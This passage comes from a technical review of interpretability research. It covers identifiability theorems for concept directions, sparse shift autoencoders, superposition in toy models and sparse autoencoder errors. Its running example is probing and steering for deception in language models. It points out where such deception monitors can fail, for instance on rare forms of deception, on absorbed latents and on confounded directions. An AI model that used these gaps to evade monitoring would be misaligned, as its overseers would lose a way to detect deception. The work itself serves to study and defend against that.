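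Inference-Time Intervention had also found that stronger steering made answers more truthful but less helpful. Rajendran and colleagues suggest that this is because truthfulness and helpfulness share some more basic concepts. A confound in the pairs would have the same effect. If the true answers were on average more cautious than the false ones, the average difference between them would include caution.

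### Datasets selected by concept

Researchers often have no pairs, only a general collection of texts and some subsets selected for particular concepts. Rajendran and colleagues proved when such subsets are enough to separate the concepts. In their model, a function maps a vector z to each text x. The function may be highly nonlinear, but it must be differentiable and map different vectors to different texts. The value of concept i is the dot product zᵢ = aᵢ·z, and the vectors aᵢ must be linearly independent.

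A subset that selects concept i at the value b keeps a text with a probability proportional to exp(−(zᵢ − b)²/2σ²). Texts near the target value usually stay in, and distant ones usually drop out. A subset can select several concepts at once. If p is the density of texts in the general collection and pₑ the density in subset e, then

ln(p(x)/pₑ(x)) = Σ (zᵢ − bₑᵢ)²/2σ² + constant, where the sum runs over the concepts that subset e selects.

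Only selected concepts appear in this formula. If true texts tend to be formal in the general collection, the association is present in both p and pₑ, and it cancels. The theorem therefore allows any correlation between concepts in the general collection. In a difference of means, the association doesn't cancel, so the result would pick up formality as well. In this setting, a confound is a concept that the selection uses, as when someone collects examples of lies only from role-play transcripts.

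Two further conditions concern which concepts each subset selects. The first uses a table with a row for each subset and a column for each concept, containing 1 where the subset selects the concept and 0 elsewhere. The table's rank must equal the number of concepts n, and some weighted sum of the log-ratios must cancel every concept's squared term while keeping every concept's linear term. The second condition is that for every concept i and every other concept j, some subset selects i but not j.

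When these conditions hold, the data determine the value of every concept for every text, up to the order of the concepts and a rescaling and shift of each. The researcher doesn't need to know which concepts each subset selects, because the proof shows that this can be recovered from the data.

The cancellation condition explains the number of datasets. With one concept and one subset, the log-ratio gives the squared distance of z from b, which a text on either side of b could have. A second subset, selected at a different value b′, removes the ambiguity because

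(z − b)² − (z − b′)² = 2(b′ − b)z + b² − b′²,

which is linear in z. For n concepts, the rank condition requires n subsets, the cancellation requires one more, and every log-ratio requires the general collection for comparison. That makes n + 2 datasets. The earlier iVAE approach (short for identifiable variational autoencoder) treats the squared and linear terms as 2n separate unknowns, so it needs 2n subsets and the general collection, or 2n + 1 datasets. For 20 concepts, the totals are 22 and 41. Rajendran and colleagues expect that n + 1 datasets would be enough under suitable assumptions, but that a proof would take more advanced algebra.

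Both totals depend on how many concepts the researcher wants to recover, whereas most earlier theorems in the field were about recovering every factor behind the data. If the texts depended on 1,000 factors, those theorems would require about 1,000 datasets, even if the researcher wanted only five concepts.

Three concepts that matter for detecting deception are a false statement (1), intent to deceive (2) and role-play (3). Subsets that select {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} meet the rank condition. The first contains lies both inside and outside role-play. Adding a fourth subset that selects {1, 2, 3} lets the squared terms cancel, with weights of 1, 1, 1 and −2, and this works unless the selected values happen to cancel too. With the general collection, the total is five datasets. A fourth subset that selected {1, 2} again at different values wouldn't work, because the only sum that cancels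 the squared terms would leave out role-play.

The theorem gives each concept a probe, but steering requires more. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the vectors that raise the first concept by one unit and leave the other two unchanged form a 4,093-dimensional family. These vectors can have very different effects on concepts other than these three.

To test the theorem, Rajendran and colleagues generated artificial data and trained a neural network to distinguish each subset from the general collection. The network's last layer had the same form as the log-ratio. They scored the result with R², which measures how well the learned values jointly predict the true ones, and with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). The MCC is the average correlation, ignoring sign, when each learned value is paired with a different true concept to make the correlations as large as possible. R² was 0.94–0.99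 in all cases, while the MCC was 0.96–0.98 with two concepts but only 0.87 with four. The learned values therefore contained nearly all the information about the concepts, but they still mixed them to some degree, since a correlation of 0.87 leaves about a quarter of the variance unexplained.

No comparable test exists for language models. In the TruthfulQA experiment, Rajendran and colleagues assume that pretraining has already recovered the concepts up to a linear map, because they consider the training data diverse enough to "essentially satisfy" the theorem's conditions. They didn't check whether the data contain the required pattern of selection, and it isn't clear what would count as a selected subset in a web-scale dataset.

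### Pairs in which several unknown concepts change

It is hard to write two texts that differ only in intent to deceive. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, drop that requirement. Their theorem allows several concepts to change within a pair and doesn't require the researcher to know which ones. It makes five assumptions:

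- Linearity: the activation is a linear function of the concept values. Changing concept k by dₖ therefore moves the activation by dₖaₖ, where aₖ is the concept's direction.
- Injectivity: the directions of all concepts that change in any pair are linearly independent. There can't be more such concepts than dimensions.
- Span: the changes, written as lists of the amounts dₖ, span the whole space of changing concepts.
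- Support variability: for each concept k, the pairs in which k stays fixed include, between them, changes in every other concept.
- Density: among pairs that change the same set of concepts, the amounts of change follow a continuous distribution that doesn't concentrate on any line or plane within the space of possible changes.

A sparse shift autoencoder is a small network trained on the activation differences. Its encoder turns each difference into a short list of codes, one for each changing concept, and its decoder rebuilds the difference as a sum of learned vectors weighted by the codes. Linearity, injectivity and span are enough to prove that the learned vectors are invertible linear mixtures of the concept directions.

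Recovering concepts only up to a linear mixture is not enough for steering. Suppose that falsehood and intent to deceive have the directions a₁ and a₂, but the autoencoder learns a₁ and a₂ − a₁. It can still reconstruct every difference exactly. For example, the difference for a lie that raises both concepts by one unit is twice the first learned vector plus the second. But steering with the second vector to increase intent to deceive would also make the model's statements less false. A classifier could still use the mixed codes, because it would learn how to combine them from a few labelled examples. Labelled examples could also correct the steering vector, but the method is meant to work without them.

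Joshi and colleagues rule out the mixtures with a sparsity constraint, which limits the average number of nonzero codes per pair to the true average number of changed concepts. Assuming support variability and density, they prove that every mixture exceeds this limit, so the learned vectors must be the concept directions themselves, in an unknown order and with unknown scales. In practice nobody knows the true average, and counting nonzero codes makes the optimisation difficult. They therefore limit the sum of the codes' absolute values and choose the limit at which repeated training runs agree best.

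Working with differences between paired texts makes the injectivity assumption plausible. A language model may represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, but concepts that stay fixed within every pair drop out of the calculation. Joshi and colleagues also suggest that researchers could form pairs easily by drawing two texts at random from a dataset. That would undo much of the benefit, because nearly everything differs between two random texts, and the number of changing concepts could again exceed the number of dimensions.

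### The separation condition

Support variability is the same combinatorial condition as Rajendran and colleagues' requirement that some subset select i but not j. The union of all change sets that omit concept k equals the set of all other concepts exactly when each other concept j belongs to at least one of those change sets. If this holds for every k, then for any two concepts, each appears in some data without the other. We can call this the separation condition. In one theorem, it applies to the concepts that a dataset selects, and in the other, to the concepts that a pair changes.

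The condition doesn't require any pair to change a single concept. The change sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} satisfy it for falsehood, intent to deceive and role-play. Such pairs are not hard to write:

| Concepts that change | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| Falsehood and intent | A seller who knows that the car has crashed admits it | The same seller denies it |
| Intent and role-play | A seller who doesn't know about the crash denies it | An actor playing a dishonest seller denies it |
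| Falsehood and role-play | A seller who knows about the crash admits it | An actor playing an uninformed seller denies it |

Assume that the three kinds of pair are equally common and that the amounts of change vary. The correct codes d₁, d₂ and d₃ have two nonzero entries for every pair. An autoencoder that learned a₂ − a₁ in place of a₂ would have the codes d₁ + d₂, d₂ and d₃. The code d₁ + d₂ is nonzero for every kind of pair, because each kind changes falsehood or intent, while d₂ and d₃ are each nonzero for two of the three kinds. The average is therefore 7/3 nonzero entries per pair, above the limit of 2, so the sparsity constraint excludes this mixture.

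Now suppose that the pairs have only the change sets {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2}. A researcher would get such pairs by turning honest statements into lies and adding a role-play instruction to some of the lies. The span condition holds, since changes of varying size in these sets fill all three dimensions. The separation condition fails because falsehood and intent always change together and role-play never changes without them. The mixture with codes d₁ + d₂, d₂ and d₃ now has two nonzero entries for {1, 2} and three for {1, 2, 3}, the same as the correct codes, so the data give no reason to prefer the correct codes over the mixture.

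These data are enough to detect role-play but not to steer it separately. In every solution that meets the limit, one code is proportional to d₃ and so measures role-play alone. But that code's vector could be a₃, a₃ − a₁, or a₃ plus any other combination of a₁ and a₂. A detector based on the code would therefore work, but steering with its vector could also change how often the model lies.

The seller pairs confound role-play with the speaker's knowledge of the crash. Both change in the second and third rows and stay fixed in the first. If the model represents this knowledge along its own direction, it is a fourth changing concept, and these pairs can't separate it from role-play. The condition covers every concept that changes in the data, including those the researcher hasn't thought of.

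A few kinds of data pair can separate many concepts. Separation holds if and only if no concept's list of change sets is contained in another's. By Sperner's theorem, six kinds of pair can separate 20 concepts, because there are 20 ways to choose three kinds from six and each concept can change in a different three. Thirteen kinds are enough for 1,000 concepts.

For selected datasets, meeting the separation condition doesn't guarantee meeting the rank condition. If hostile tone is added as concept 4, subsets that select {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {1, 3} and {2, 4} separate every pair of concepts. But the table's rank is only 3, because its first two rows have the same sum as its last two.

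Both conditions also either hold or fail, without accounting for limited data. For example, the separation condition holds if falsehood and intent change together in 98% of pairs, falsehood changes alone in 1%, and intent changes alone in 1%. But the correct codes then average 1.98 nonzero entries, compared with 1.99 for the mixture above. With a few hundred pairs and an approximate optimiser, such a small difference is unlikely to determine which codes the optimiser finds.

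### Concepts that are either on or off

The density assumption is a problem for the three-concept example, because a statement is usually either true or false and a speaker is either playing a role or not. Joshi and colleagues note that changes with only finitely many possible values violate the assumption. If every change in the seller pairs has a size of exactly one, the differences are always a₁ + a₂, a₂ + a₃ or a₁ + a₃. An autoencoder could use these three sums as its learned vectors and describe every pair with a single nonzero code, while the correct directions need two. The sparsity constraint would therefore allow the wrong vectors, and stronger pressure towards sparsity would favour them.

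The theorem may still apply to some on/off concepts if the model represents them by degrees. For example, activations might vary with how strongly the text suggests that the speaker is lying. Researchers would have to check whether the model does this.

Knowing which concepts change in each pair removes the difficulty. Write m₁₂ for the average difference over pairs that change falsehood and intent, and similarly for the other sets. Then

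a₁ = (m₁₂ + m₁₃ − m₂₃)/2.

This requires only a full-rank table of change sets, not sparsity or varying amounts of change. The change sets {1}, {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3} would also work, although they violate the separation condition. Researchers need separation when they don't know which concepts change, but full rank is enough if they have labels for every concept that changes consistently.

The labels for falsehood alone would not be enough to isolate a₁. Averaging all the seller pairs in which a true statement becomes false gives a₁ plus half of a₂ and half of a₃. If the three directions are orthogonal and of equal length, this average has a cosine of 0.82 with a₁.

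### Tests on artificial data and on language models

Joshi and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data that met their assumptions, and the results agreed with their theorem about sparsity. With three concepts, of which at most two changed in any pair, the sparse shift autoencoder had an MCC of 0.999, compared with 0.873 for the same kind of network without the sparsity constraint. With ten concepts and up to seven changes, the scores were 0.993 and 0.769.

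They then applied it to last-layer activations of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They compared it with linear probes and several ordinary sparse autoencoders, which work on the activations themselves rather than on differences.

| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Best ordinary sparse autoencoder | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words translated between English and French | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
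| Words that change gender, language or both | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Words translated into French or German | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The sparse shift autoencoder's largest advantage is on the translations into French or German, which Joshi and colleagues designed as a test with correlated concepts. On the three safety-related datasets, linear probes scored higher than the sparse shift autoencoder, and for refusal its lead over ordinary sparse autoencoders is smaller than the variation between its own training runs. In Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, it scored 0.43 for sycophancy, compared with 0.49 for the best ordinary sparse autoencoder and 0.98 for the linear probe.

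The TruthfulQA score does not measure how well concepts are separated because, according to the researchers, only one concept varies in that dataset. The MCC there is just the correlation between one code and the truth label. The sycophancy and refusal data also consist of contrast pairs built around one behaviour. The word lists do vary two concepts, but they include pairs that change only one. None of the language-model tests with known concepts covers the case that makes the theorem interesting, in which every pair changes several concepts. The only evidence for that case comes from the artificial data, in which the sizes of the changes varied continuously.

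A high MCC also doesn't guarantee good steering. The theorem assumes that the autoencoder has exactly as many codes as there are changing concepts. When Joshi and colleagues gave it more codes, the MCC on the word lists fell from 0.99 to between 0.70 and 0.76, but adding the learned vectors to activations brought those activations closer to the intended targets. They say it is unclear whether the lower scores reflect more mixing. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) had already reported that measures of how well a model has separated its factors do not always agree.

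Steered text provides a more direct test. Joshi and colleagues took a gender vector from a collection of short biographies and added it while Gemma-2-2B continued sentences about people in stereotypically male jobs. It produced female pronouns at a lower strength than the corresponding vector from an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Their measure counted only gendered words, so it would miss another change that appears in the sample outputs. Without steering, the three continuations of "The CEO of the tech startup announced" were about a temporary shutdown, layoffs and a new vision for healthcare. At the three highest strengths, seven of the nine continuations had the CEO resigning, retiring or stepping down. This could come from a confound in the vector or from the model's own associations, since "announced her" often leads to "resignation". Twelve short samples can't show which explanation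 is right.

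## How frequency and co-occurrence arrange concepts that share dimensions

Extraction data that meet the separation condition can reveal a concept's direction but can't change how the model arranges its directions. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions per token and very probably represents more concepts than that. When directions outnumber dimensions, some must overlap, so reading or changing one concept also affects others. Which concepts overlap depends partly on how often each one occurs in the training data and which others it occurs with. Most of the evidence comes from networks small enough for researchers to choose the concepts.

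### The least possible overlap

Suppose that a text gives N concepts the values f₁, …, f_N, and that the model stores them in M dimensions as

h = Wf = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + … + f_N a_N,

where the columns of W are the concept directions aᵢ, each of length 1. The obvious way to read concept i is to take the dot product of h with its direction:

aᵢ·h = fᵢ + Σ (aᵢ·aⱼ)fⱼ, where the sum runs over every other concept j.

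The sum is the interference. If the directions for deception and crime fiction have a dot product of 0.3, a crime story without any deception still scores 0.3 for deception. With N ≤ M, the model can make all the directions perpendicular, and the interference disappears. With N > M it can't. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, review how small the overlaps can then be:

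1. Collect the dot products in the N × N table G = WᵀW. Its diagonal entries are all 1 and add up to N.
2. The directions lie in M dimensions, so G has at most M nonzero eigenvalues. These also add up to N.
3. If M numbers add up to N, their squares add up to at least N²/M. The squared eigenvalues of G have the same sum as its squared entries, so the squared entries also add up to at least N²/M.
4. Subtracting N for the diagonal leaves at least N(N−M)/M, spread over N(N−1) entries. The largest squared overlap can't be smaller than their average.

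The largest overlap is therefore at least √((N−M)/((N−1)M)), which is known as the Welch bound. For 12 concepts in 4 dimensions, this is √(8/44), or about 0.43. Reaching the bound would require every pair to overlap equally, but at most six directions can do that in four dimensions. In the best arrangement of 12, the largest overlap is 0.5, and each direction is perpendicular to three of the others and overlaps with the remaining eight.

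For 100,000 concepts in 4,096 dimensions, the bound on overlap is about 0.015, but small overlaps add up. If 400 other concepts are active with value 1, and their overlaps of 0.015 have random signs, the typical interference is √400 × 0.015, or about 0.3. Superposition is therefore practical only if few concepts are active at once.

### A dimension of its own, a shared one, or none

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed when a trained network accepts this cost. They generated lists of concept values x in which each value was zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise fell between 0 and 1. The network compressed each list to h = Wx and tried to restore it as

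x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and b is a list of learned offsets. The training loss multiplied each concept's squared error by an importance that the researchers had assigned. With five concepts of different importance in two dimensions, the arrangement depended on sparsity:

| Share of values that are zero | What the network stores |
|---|---|
| 0% | The two most important concepts, in perpendicular directions |
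| 80% | The four most important, in two pairs of opposite directions |
| 90% | All five, arranged as a pentagon |

A simpler case shows why. Suppose two concepts are each independently present (1) with probability p and otherwise absent (0), and the network has a single dimension to store them. The first has importance 1 and the second has importance I ≤ 1. The network can store the first perfectly and always output the average for the second, which gives an expected loss of Ip(1−p). Or it can point them in opposite directions, so that h = f₁ − f₂. Then ReLU(h) recovers the first concept and ReLU(−h) the second, except when both are present and cancel out, which gives an expected loss of (1+I)p². Sharing the dimension gives a lower loss when p < I/(1+2I). Two equally important concepts should therefore share if each is present less than a third of the time, but if the second is only a tenth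 as important, the threshold falls to one twelfth.

When Elhage and colleagues varied importance and sparsity in networks of this size, they found the same three outcomes, with sharp boundaries between them: the second concept had its own dimension, shared one, or was not represented. In larger networks with 400 equal concepts and 30 dimensions, the concepts formed small, mutually perpendicular groups, such as opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. The researchers suspect that these neat shapes are partly specific to the toy model.

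A concept's importance in a language model is how much it helps predict the next token. Pretraining doesn't give a concept extra weight just because developers want to monitor it.

### What each kind of decoder can read

Sharing a dimension works in this example because of the ReLU. When each concept is present 1% of the time, the ReLU decoder explains 99% of each concept's variance. Shi and colleagues show that no linear decoder can explain more than 50%, however rare the concepts are, because half of the variance in h always comes from the other concept.

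This limit applies to estimating a concept's value. A linear probe used as a classifier also applies a threshold, which removes some of the interference, as the ReLU does. At p = 0.01, ranking texts by h detects the first concept with an AUROC of 0.995. Yet every text that contains only the second concept scores −1, well below a text that contains neither. A probe can therefore have a nearly perfect AUROC even when another concept strongly interferes with its score.

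Three concepts can share a plane if their directions are 120° apart, and a ReLU decoder recovers any one of them exactly if it occurs alone. But if all three are equally present, their directions add up to zero. The activation is then the same as for a text with none of them, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart. The arrangement is good only for data in which this combination is rare.

The number of dimensions needed depends on both N, the total number of concepts, and k, the number active at once. Shi and colleagues report a theorem by Garg and others that if a single linear map must read every combination of k active concepts to within a fixed error, the number of dimensions it needs grows roughly as k² log N. For sparse optimisation, which searches each activation separately for the fewest concepts that explain it, the number grows only as k log(N/k). If we ignore constant factors,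 ten active concepts out of a million require about 1,400 dimensions for the linear map and 115 for sparse optimisation. Doubling the number of active concepts roughly quadruples the first figure and doubles the second.

The linear requirement covers the worst case, so a probe that only has to work on typical texts can do so without fully meeting it. But a concept that a linear probe detects poorly may still be present in the activations and available to the model's later, nonlinear layers.

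### Rare concepts come last

In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) studied the same toy model at a larger scale, with 10,000 equally important concepts, of which about 50 were active at a time. In narrow networks, the concepts split into two groups, one with directions of substantial length and one with directions of almost no length, even when all the concepts were equally frequent. As the researchers widened the network, more concepts gained directions until all of them had one.

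Below a certain width, most of the loss comes from missing concepts, and above it from interference. That width grows as E log(N/E), where N is the total number of concepts and E is the average number that are active. The requirement for sparse optimisation has the same form. With 50 active concepts out of 10,000, the formula gives about 265 dimensions, up to a constant factor.

When some concepts are more frequent than others, frequency determines which ones a network fails to represent. When Guo and colleagues varied how common concepts were, the network represented the most frequent ones first and the rarest last. Frequent concepts also overlapped less with the rest, which reduced interference. Making the frequencies more unequal increased the width needed to represent every concept but lowered the total loss.

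Elhage and colleagues saw a small version of this in the pentagon. Making one concept more frequent pushed the other four directions away from it, and making it less frequent brought them closer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the model stopped representing the rare concept.

If language models behave like the toy model, a concept that is rare in pretraining may have a short direction with a lot of interference, or no direction of its own. Extraction data can't recover a direction that the model never formed. As evidence from language models, Guo and colleagues cite one study that distilled a language model into narrower students. The students' loss stopped improving at a floor, which the researchers attributed to dropped concepts. But the toy model treats all concepts as equally important, whereas a rare concept in real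 text may matter a great deal to prediction whenever it occurs.

### Concepts that occur together

The concepts in these experiments were mostly independent, but deception is correlated with the topics, speakers and styles that accompany it. To test correlation, Elhage and colleagues made certain concepts always active at the same time, though with unrelated values. If there was room, the network gave these concepts perpendicular directions, which makes sense because interference does the most harm between concepts that are often active together. In a network with 10 dimensions and two sets of 10 such concepts, the directions within each set were nearly perpendicular, and the overlaps were between the sets.

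When the network had fewer dimensions, it placed correlated concepts side by side. With even fewer, it merged them, storing their sum and discarding their difference. Concepts that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions.

If a model has stored only the sum of falsehood and intent to deceive, contrast pairs that vary them separately will still produce differences along the same line, and no method of analysis can split it. The separation condition on extraction data is therefore useful only if the model learned two directions during training.

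In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) replaced the artificial correlations with real ones. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out common function words, and recorded which of them appeared in each block of 20 lines or paragraphs. They then trained an autoencoder like that of Elhage and colleagues to compress and reconstruct each of the resulting 1.6 million lists. Because each word counts as a concept, the researchers know exactly which concepts each list contains, yet the words still occur together as they do in ordinary writing.

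With 200 dimensions, related words formed clusters, such as sports terms or proper names. With 800 dimensions, the clusters were weaker, but they returned when the researchers added weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. Prieto and colleagues explain this by the size of the weights. Giving each of 10,000 words its own direction of length 1 requires squared weights totaling about 10,000, while describing the same lists through 200 shared patterns requires a total of 200.

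This works if the words vary mostly along a limited number of shared patterns, because interference can then help. "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, so their directions overlap, and when "December" is present it helps reconstruct "Christmas". When all 12 months appear, their contributions to "Christmas" almost cancel. The months form a circle in calendar order. A linear decoder explained 98% of their variance, although no two of their directions were perpendicular.

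The result also complicates the argument that circles of days or months contradict the linear representation hypothesis because they are concepts with no single direction. A circle of months can arise when a network compresses twelve separate concepts that occur in calendar order. But networks trained to add numbers on a clock face form circles even when the data has no correlations, because they compute with the sine and cosine of an angle.

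Elhage and colleagues found that networks tend to give correlated concepts perpendicular directions, while Prieto and colleagues found them clustered. Both findings can hold because the arrangement depends on how many dimensions the network has. In an experiment with 12 concepts correlated around a ring, the network arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions, in opposite pairs when it had six to ten, and perpendicular to one another when it had twelve. Different groups of concepts in the same network can also be at different stages of this progression. As the researchers widened the Wikipedia network, the months became perpendicular while the Roman numerals still overlapped in numerical order.

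Helpful interference makes it harder to read a concept by itself. The network reconstructed "Beatles" and the band members' surnames fairly well in context, explaining over 50% of their variance, but almost failed when one of the words appeared alone. In 81% of the passages containing "Beatles", the surrounding words improved its reconstruction. The network reconstructs the word largely from those surrounding words, and a negative offset in the ReLU decoder prevents it from reconstructing "Beatles" when they appear without it. A linear score along the "Beatles" direction has no such filter, so related words can raise the score even when "Beatles" is absent. By analogy, a model that learned about deception mainly from crime stories and political scandals might give partial deception scores to honest texts on the same subjects, though this experiment didn't test such abstract concepts.

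Frequency affected readability here too. In the network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could explain at least half of the variance of the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear decoder to reach that level.

Correlation helps researchers by making the arrangement more repeatable. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to decide which of several classes had the most evidence. They compared the angles between class directions in 45 pairs of training runs for each kind of data. The angles varied widely between runs when the inputs were independent, partly agreed when the inputs were coupled in pairs, and were nearly identical when all the classes were correlated around a ring.

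This is evidence that training can determine angles that the theory of next-token prediction leaves undetermined. However, the illustrated case has seven classes in two dimensions, and it isn't known how far the effect extends to the middle layers of a language model.

### Recovering directions without labels

In the toy models, researchers can simply inspect W. In a language model they have only activations, and the most common tool for recovering directions from them is the sparse autoencoder. It works like the sparse shift autoencoder, but on the activations themselves instead of differences between paired texts. It also has far more codes, one for each of perhaps tens of thousands of units called latents, each with its own learned direction. For any one activation, nearly all of the codes are zero. The original version minimises

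‖h − h′‖² + λ × (sum of the codes),

where h′ is the reconstruction and λ sets the penalty for using many latents. Unlike probes and contrast pairs, this requires no labels.

Each latent's direction is meant to match one of the model's concept directions, but the loss measures only reconstruction and sparsity, and wrong directions sometimes score better on both. Shi and colleagues describe three common errors.

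**Splitting** divides one concept among several latents. Makelov and others generated points from two round clusters in 100 dimensions, so the correct number of latents was two. But a dictionary (a set of latent directions) with 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower loss than the best two-latent dictionary for every λ up to about 7, because with more latents to choose from, a single active latent can be closer to each point. In GPT-2 small, the same researchers found a yes-or-no property of word order spread over at least ten latents, each active on a small set of prompts with no obvious theme. Some splits may reflect real subtypes of a concept, but splitting can lower the loss even when they don't.

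In **absorption**, a concept's latent fails to activate on some of the cases it should cover. For example, the concepts "begins with S" and "is the word *short*" might have perpendicular directions a₁ and a₂. The second concept implies the first, so if the latents have these same directions, the word "short" activates both, and its codes add up to 2. If instead the first latent doesn't activate on "short" and the second has the direction a₁ + a₂, the reconstruction is still exact, but the codes add up to only 1 (or 1.41 if the latent's direction must have length 1). The sparsity penalty is therefore lower when the first latent misses "short".

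Chanin and others found this case in Gemma-2-2B. A latent that generally responded to words beginning with S didn't activate on "short", but a latent specific to that word did. Removing the specific latent lowered the model's score for the correct first letter, relative to the other letters, by more than 6. No other latent had an effect as large as 0.5. The effect disappeared when the researchers used a linear probe to find the "begins with S" direction and removed that direction from the specific latent. Across many dictionaries, average absorption rates reached about 35%, with higher rates in larger and sparser dictionaries. A latent for deception could have the same kind of gap. If flattery had its own latent, the deception latent might not activate on insincere praise, and reading the texts that activate it most strongly wouldn't reveal the omission.

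**Hedging** is the opposite error, in which a dictionary with too few latents combines correlated concepts. Suppose concept B appears in half of the texts that contain concept A, and never without A. If their directions are perpendicular and the autoencoder has one latent for both, the best reconstruction comes from a direction with a cosine of 0.85 with A and 0.53 with B. Steering with that latent would change both concepts. Chanin and others found that this mixing increases as dictionaries become narrower. Allowing too few active latents also mixes correlated concepts, and allowing too many produces a different kind of mixture. Chanin and a co-author concluded that many commonly used dictionaries allow too few.

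Absorption and hedging come from correlations in the data and from the autoencoder's loss. Neither needs superposition, since both occur in these examples with perpendicular directions. Shi and colleagues add that a merged latent accurately describes the model if the model itself has merged the two concepts.

### Different runs and random directions

If latents matched the model's own concepts, retraining the autoencoder from a different random start should produce the same ones. Leask and others found that 94% of the latents in one dictionary of 3,072 had a counterpart in a second, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Gerasimov and others found that the latents that reappeared across runs carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while the unstable ones responded mainly to rare, superficial features of the text. The unstable latents lay within a smaller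 subspace that did reappear from run to run. This suggests that training the autoencoder reliably finds the subspace but does not determine the directions within it, much as next-token prediction leaves a linear map undetermined.

Agreement between runs doesn't establish that the directions are correct. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested whether autoencoders recover the correct directions by generating activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. Each autoencoder had the correct number of latents and sparsity. When all the concepts were equally frequent, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions, and one of these found only three. The fourth design, TopK, which fixes the number of active latents per activation, recovered 99.9% of the directions.

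They then made the frequencies very unequal, as in real text. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered directions belonged to the most frequent concepts.

This test is demanding because, by the k log(N/k) rule, reading 20 active concepts out of 3,200 takes on the order of 100 dimensions, which is all that the test provides. But TopK's success with equal frequencies shows that the directions can be found, so the rule doesn't explain the other designs' poorer results. The second result is more worrying for safety because an autoencoder trained on ordinary text may miss a rare form of deception even if the model represents it clearly. Adding more examples of deception to the autoencoder's training data might help, although this experiment didn't include that.

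Korznikov and colleagues also compared fully trained autoencoders with restricted ones on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. In one restricted version, each latent's direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. On Gemma-2-2B, this version did almost as well as the fully trained autoencoder, explaining 79% of the variance compared with 85%. One language model described each latent in words, and another used the descriptions to predict which texts would activate it. The predictions were 88% accurate for the restricted version and 90% for the fully trained one. On a test that edits one fact about a city, such as its country, while leaving others unchanged, the restricted version scored 0.73 and the fully trained one 0.72.

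These results undermine the usual evidence that latents match a model's concepts, but "barely trained" is a misleading description of the restricted version, which can still learn a substantial amount. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given concept. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with that concept.

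A stricter comparison keeps the directions completely random. Full training explained 85% of the variance, compared with 58% for random directions, and scored 0.72–0.74 on the editing test, compared with 0.57–0.62. But both reached 70% accuracy at detecting a concept such as sentiment or topic from the single best latent. With 73,728 latents available, one will often correlate with the concept by chance. So finding a latent that detects deception is weak evidence that the autoencoder has isolated the model's direction for deception.

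### Where recovered latents help

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, without rejecting the method. Some evaluations do distinguish learned directions from random ones. Shi and colleagues point to one by Makelov and others, which tests whether changing a few latents has the same effect on the model's behaviour as changing a known property of the prompt. In that test, dictionaries with random directions did markedly worse than trained ones.

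When researchers can already name and label a concept, a supervised probe usually works better than an autoencoder, as it did for truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal in the comparison by Joshi and colleagues. Autoencoders are more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for. Researchers have used a related method, trained on the activations of two models at once, to isolate an expected difference in the models' behaviour, although its first version also produced differences that came partly from its training loss. Researchers used another related method, which imitates the computation inside a model's layers, to help trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at its answers. They judged its explanations satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

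A latent found in this way is a good starting hypothesis, but its direction still needs the same tests as any other.

### Separating concepts that must overlap

If 12 concept directions lie in a four-dimensional space and any 11 of them span it, no nonzero vector is perpendicular to 11 of them. A linear probe therefore can't read one concept while ignoring all the others, whatever extraction data the researcher uses. The researcher may still be able to isolate the concept's direction exactly, using contrast pairs that vary only a few concepts, but superposition limits what they can do with it afterwards.

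However, a probe can be made insensitive to a chosen set of concepts. In 4,096 dimensions, it can detect its target while being perpendicular to the directions of up to 4,095 other concepts, as long as the target's direction isn't a weighted sum of theirs. For a deception probe, the set might include role-play, hostile tone and fictional settings. "Separable" then means separable from these concepts, and the researcher has to name them.

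How hard it is to separate concepts that share dimensions depends on how the model has arranged them. If the directions for deception and role-play have a cosine of 0.9, only 0.44 of deception's unit length is perpendicular to role-play. A probe that doesn't respond to role-play must then have weights 2.3 times as long to give the same score for deception, which will usually amplify interference from other concepts. The hardest concepts to separate are therefore those that often occurred together in training and that the model placed in similar directions because it had too few dimensions, while concepts that it merged can't be separated at all.

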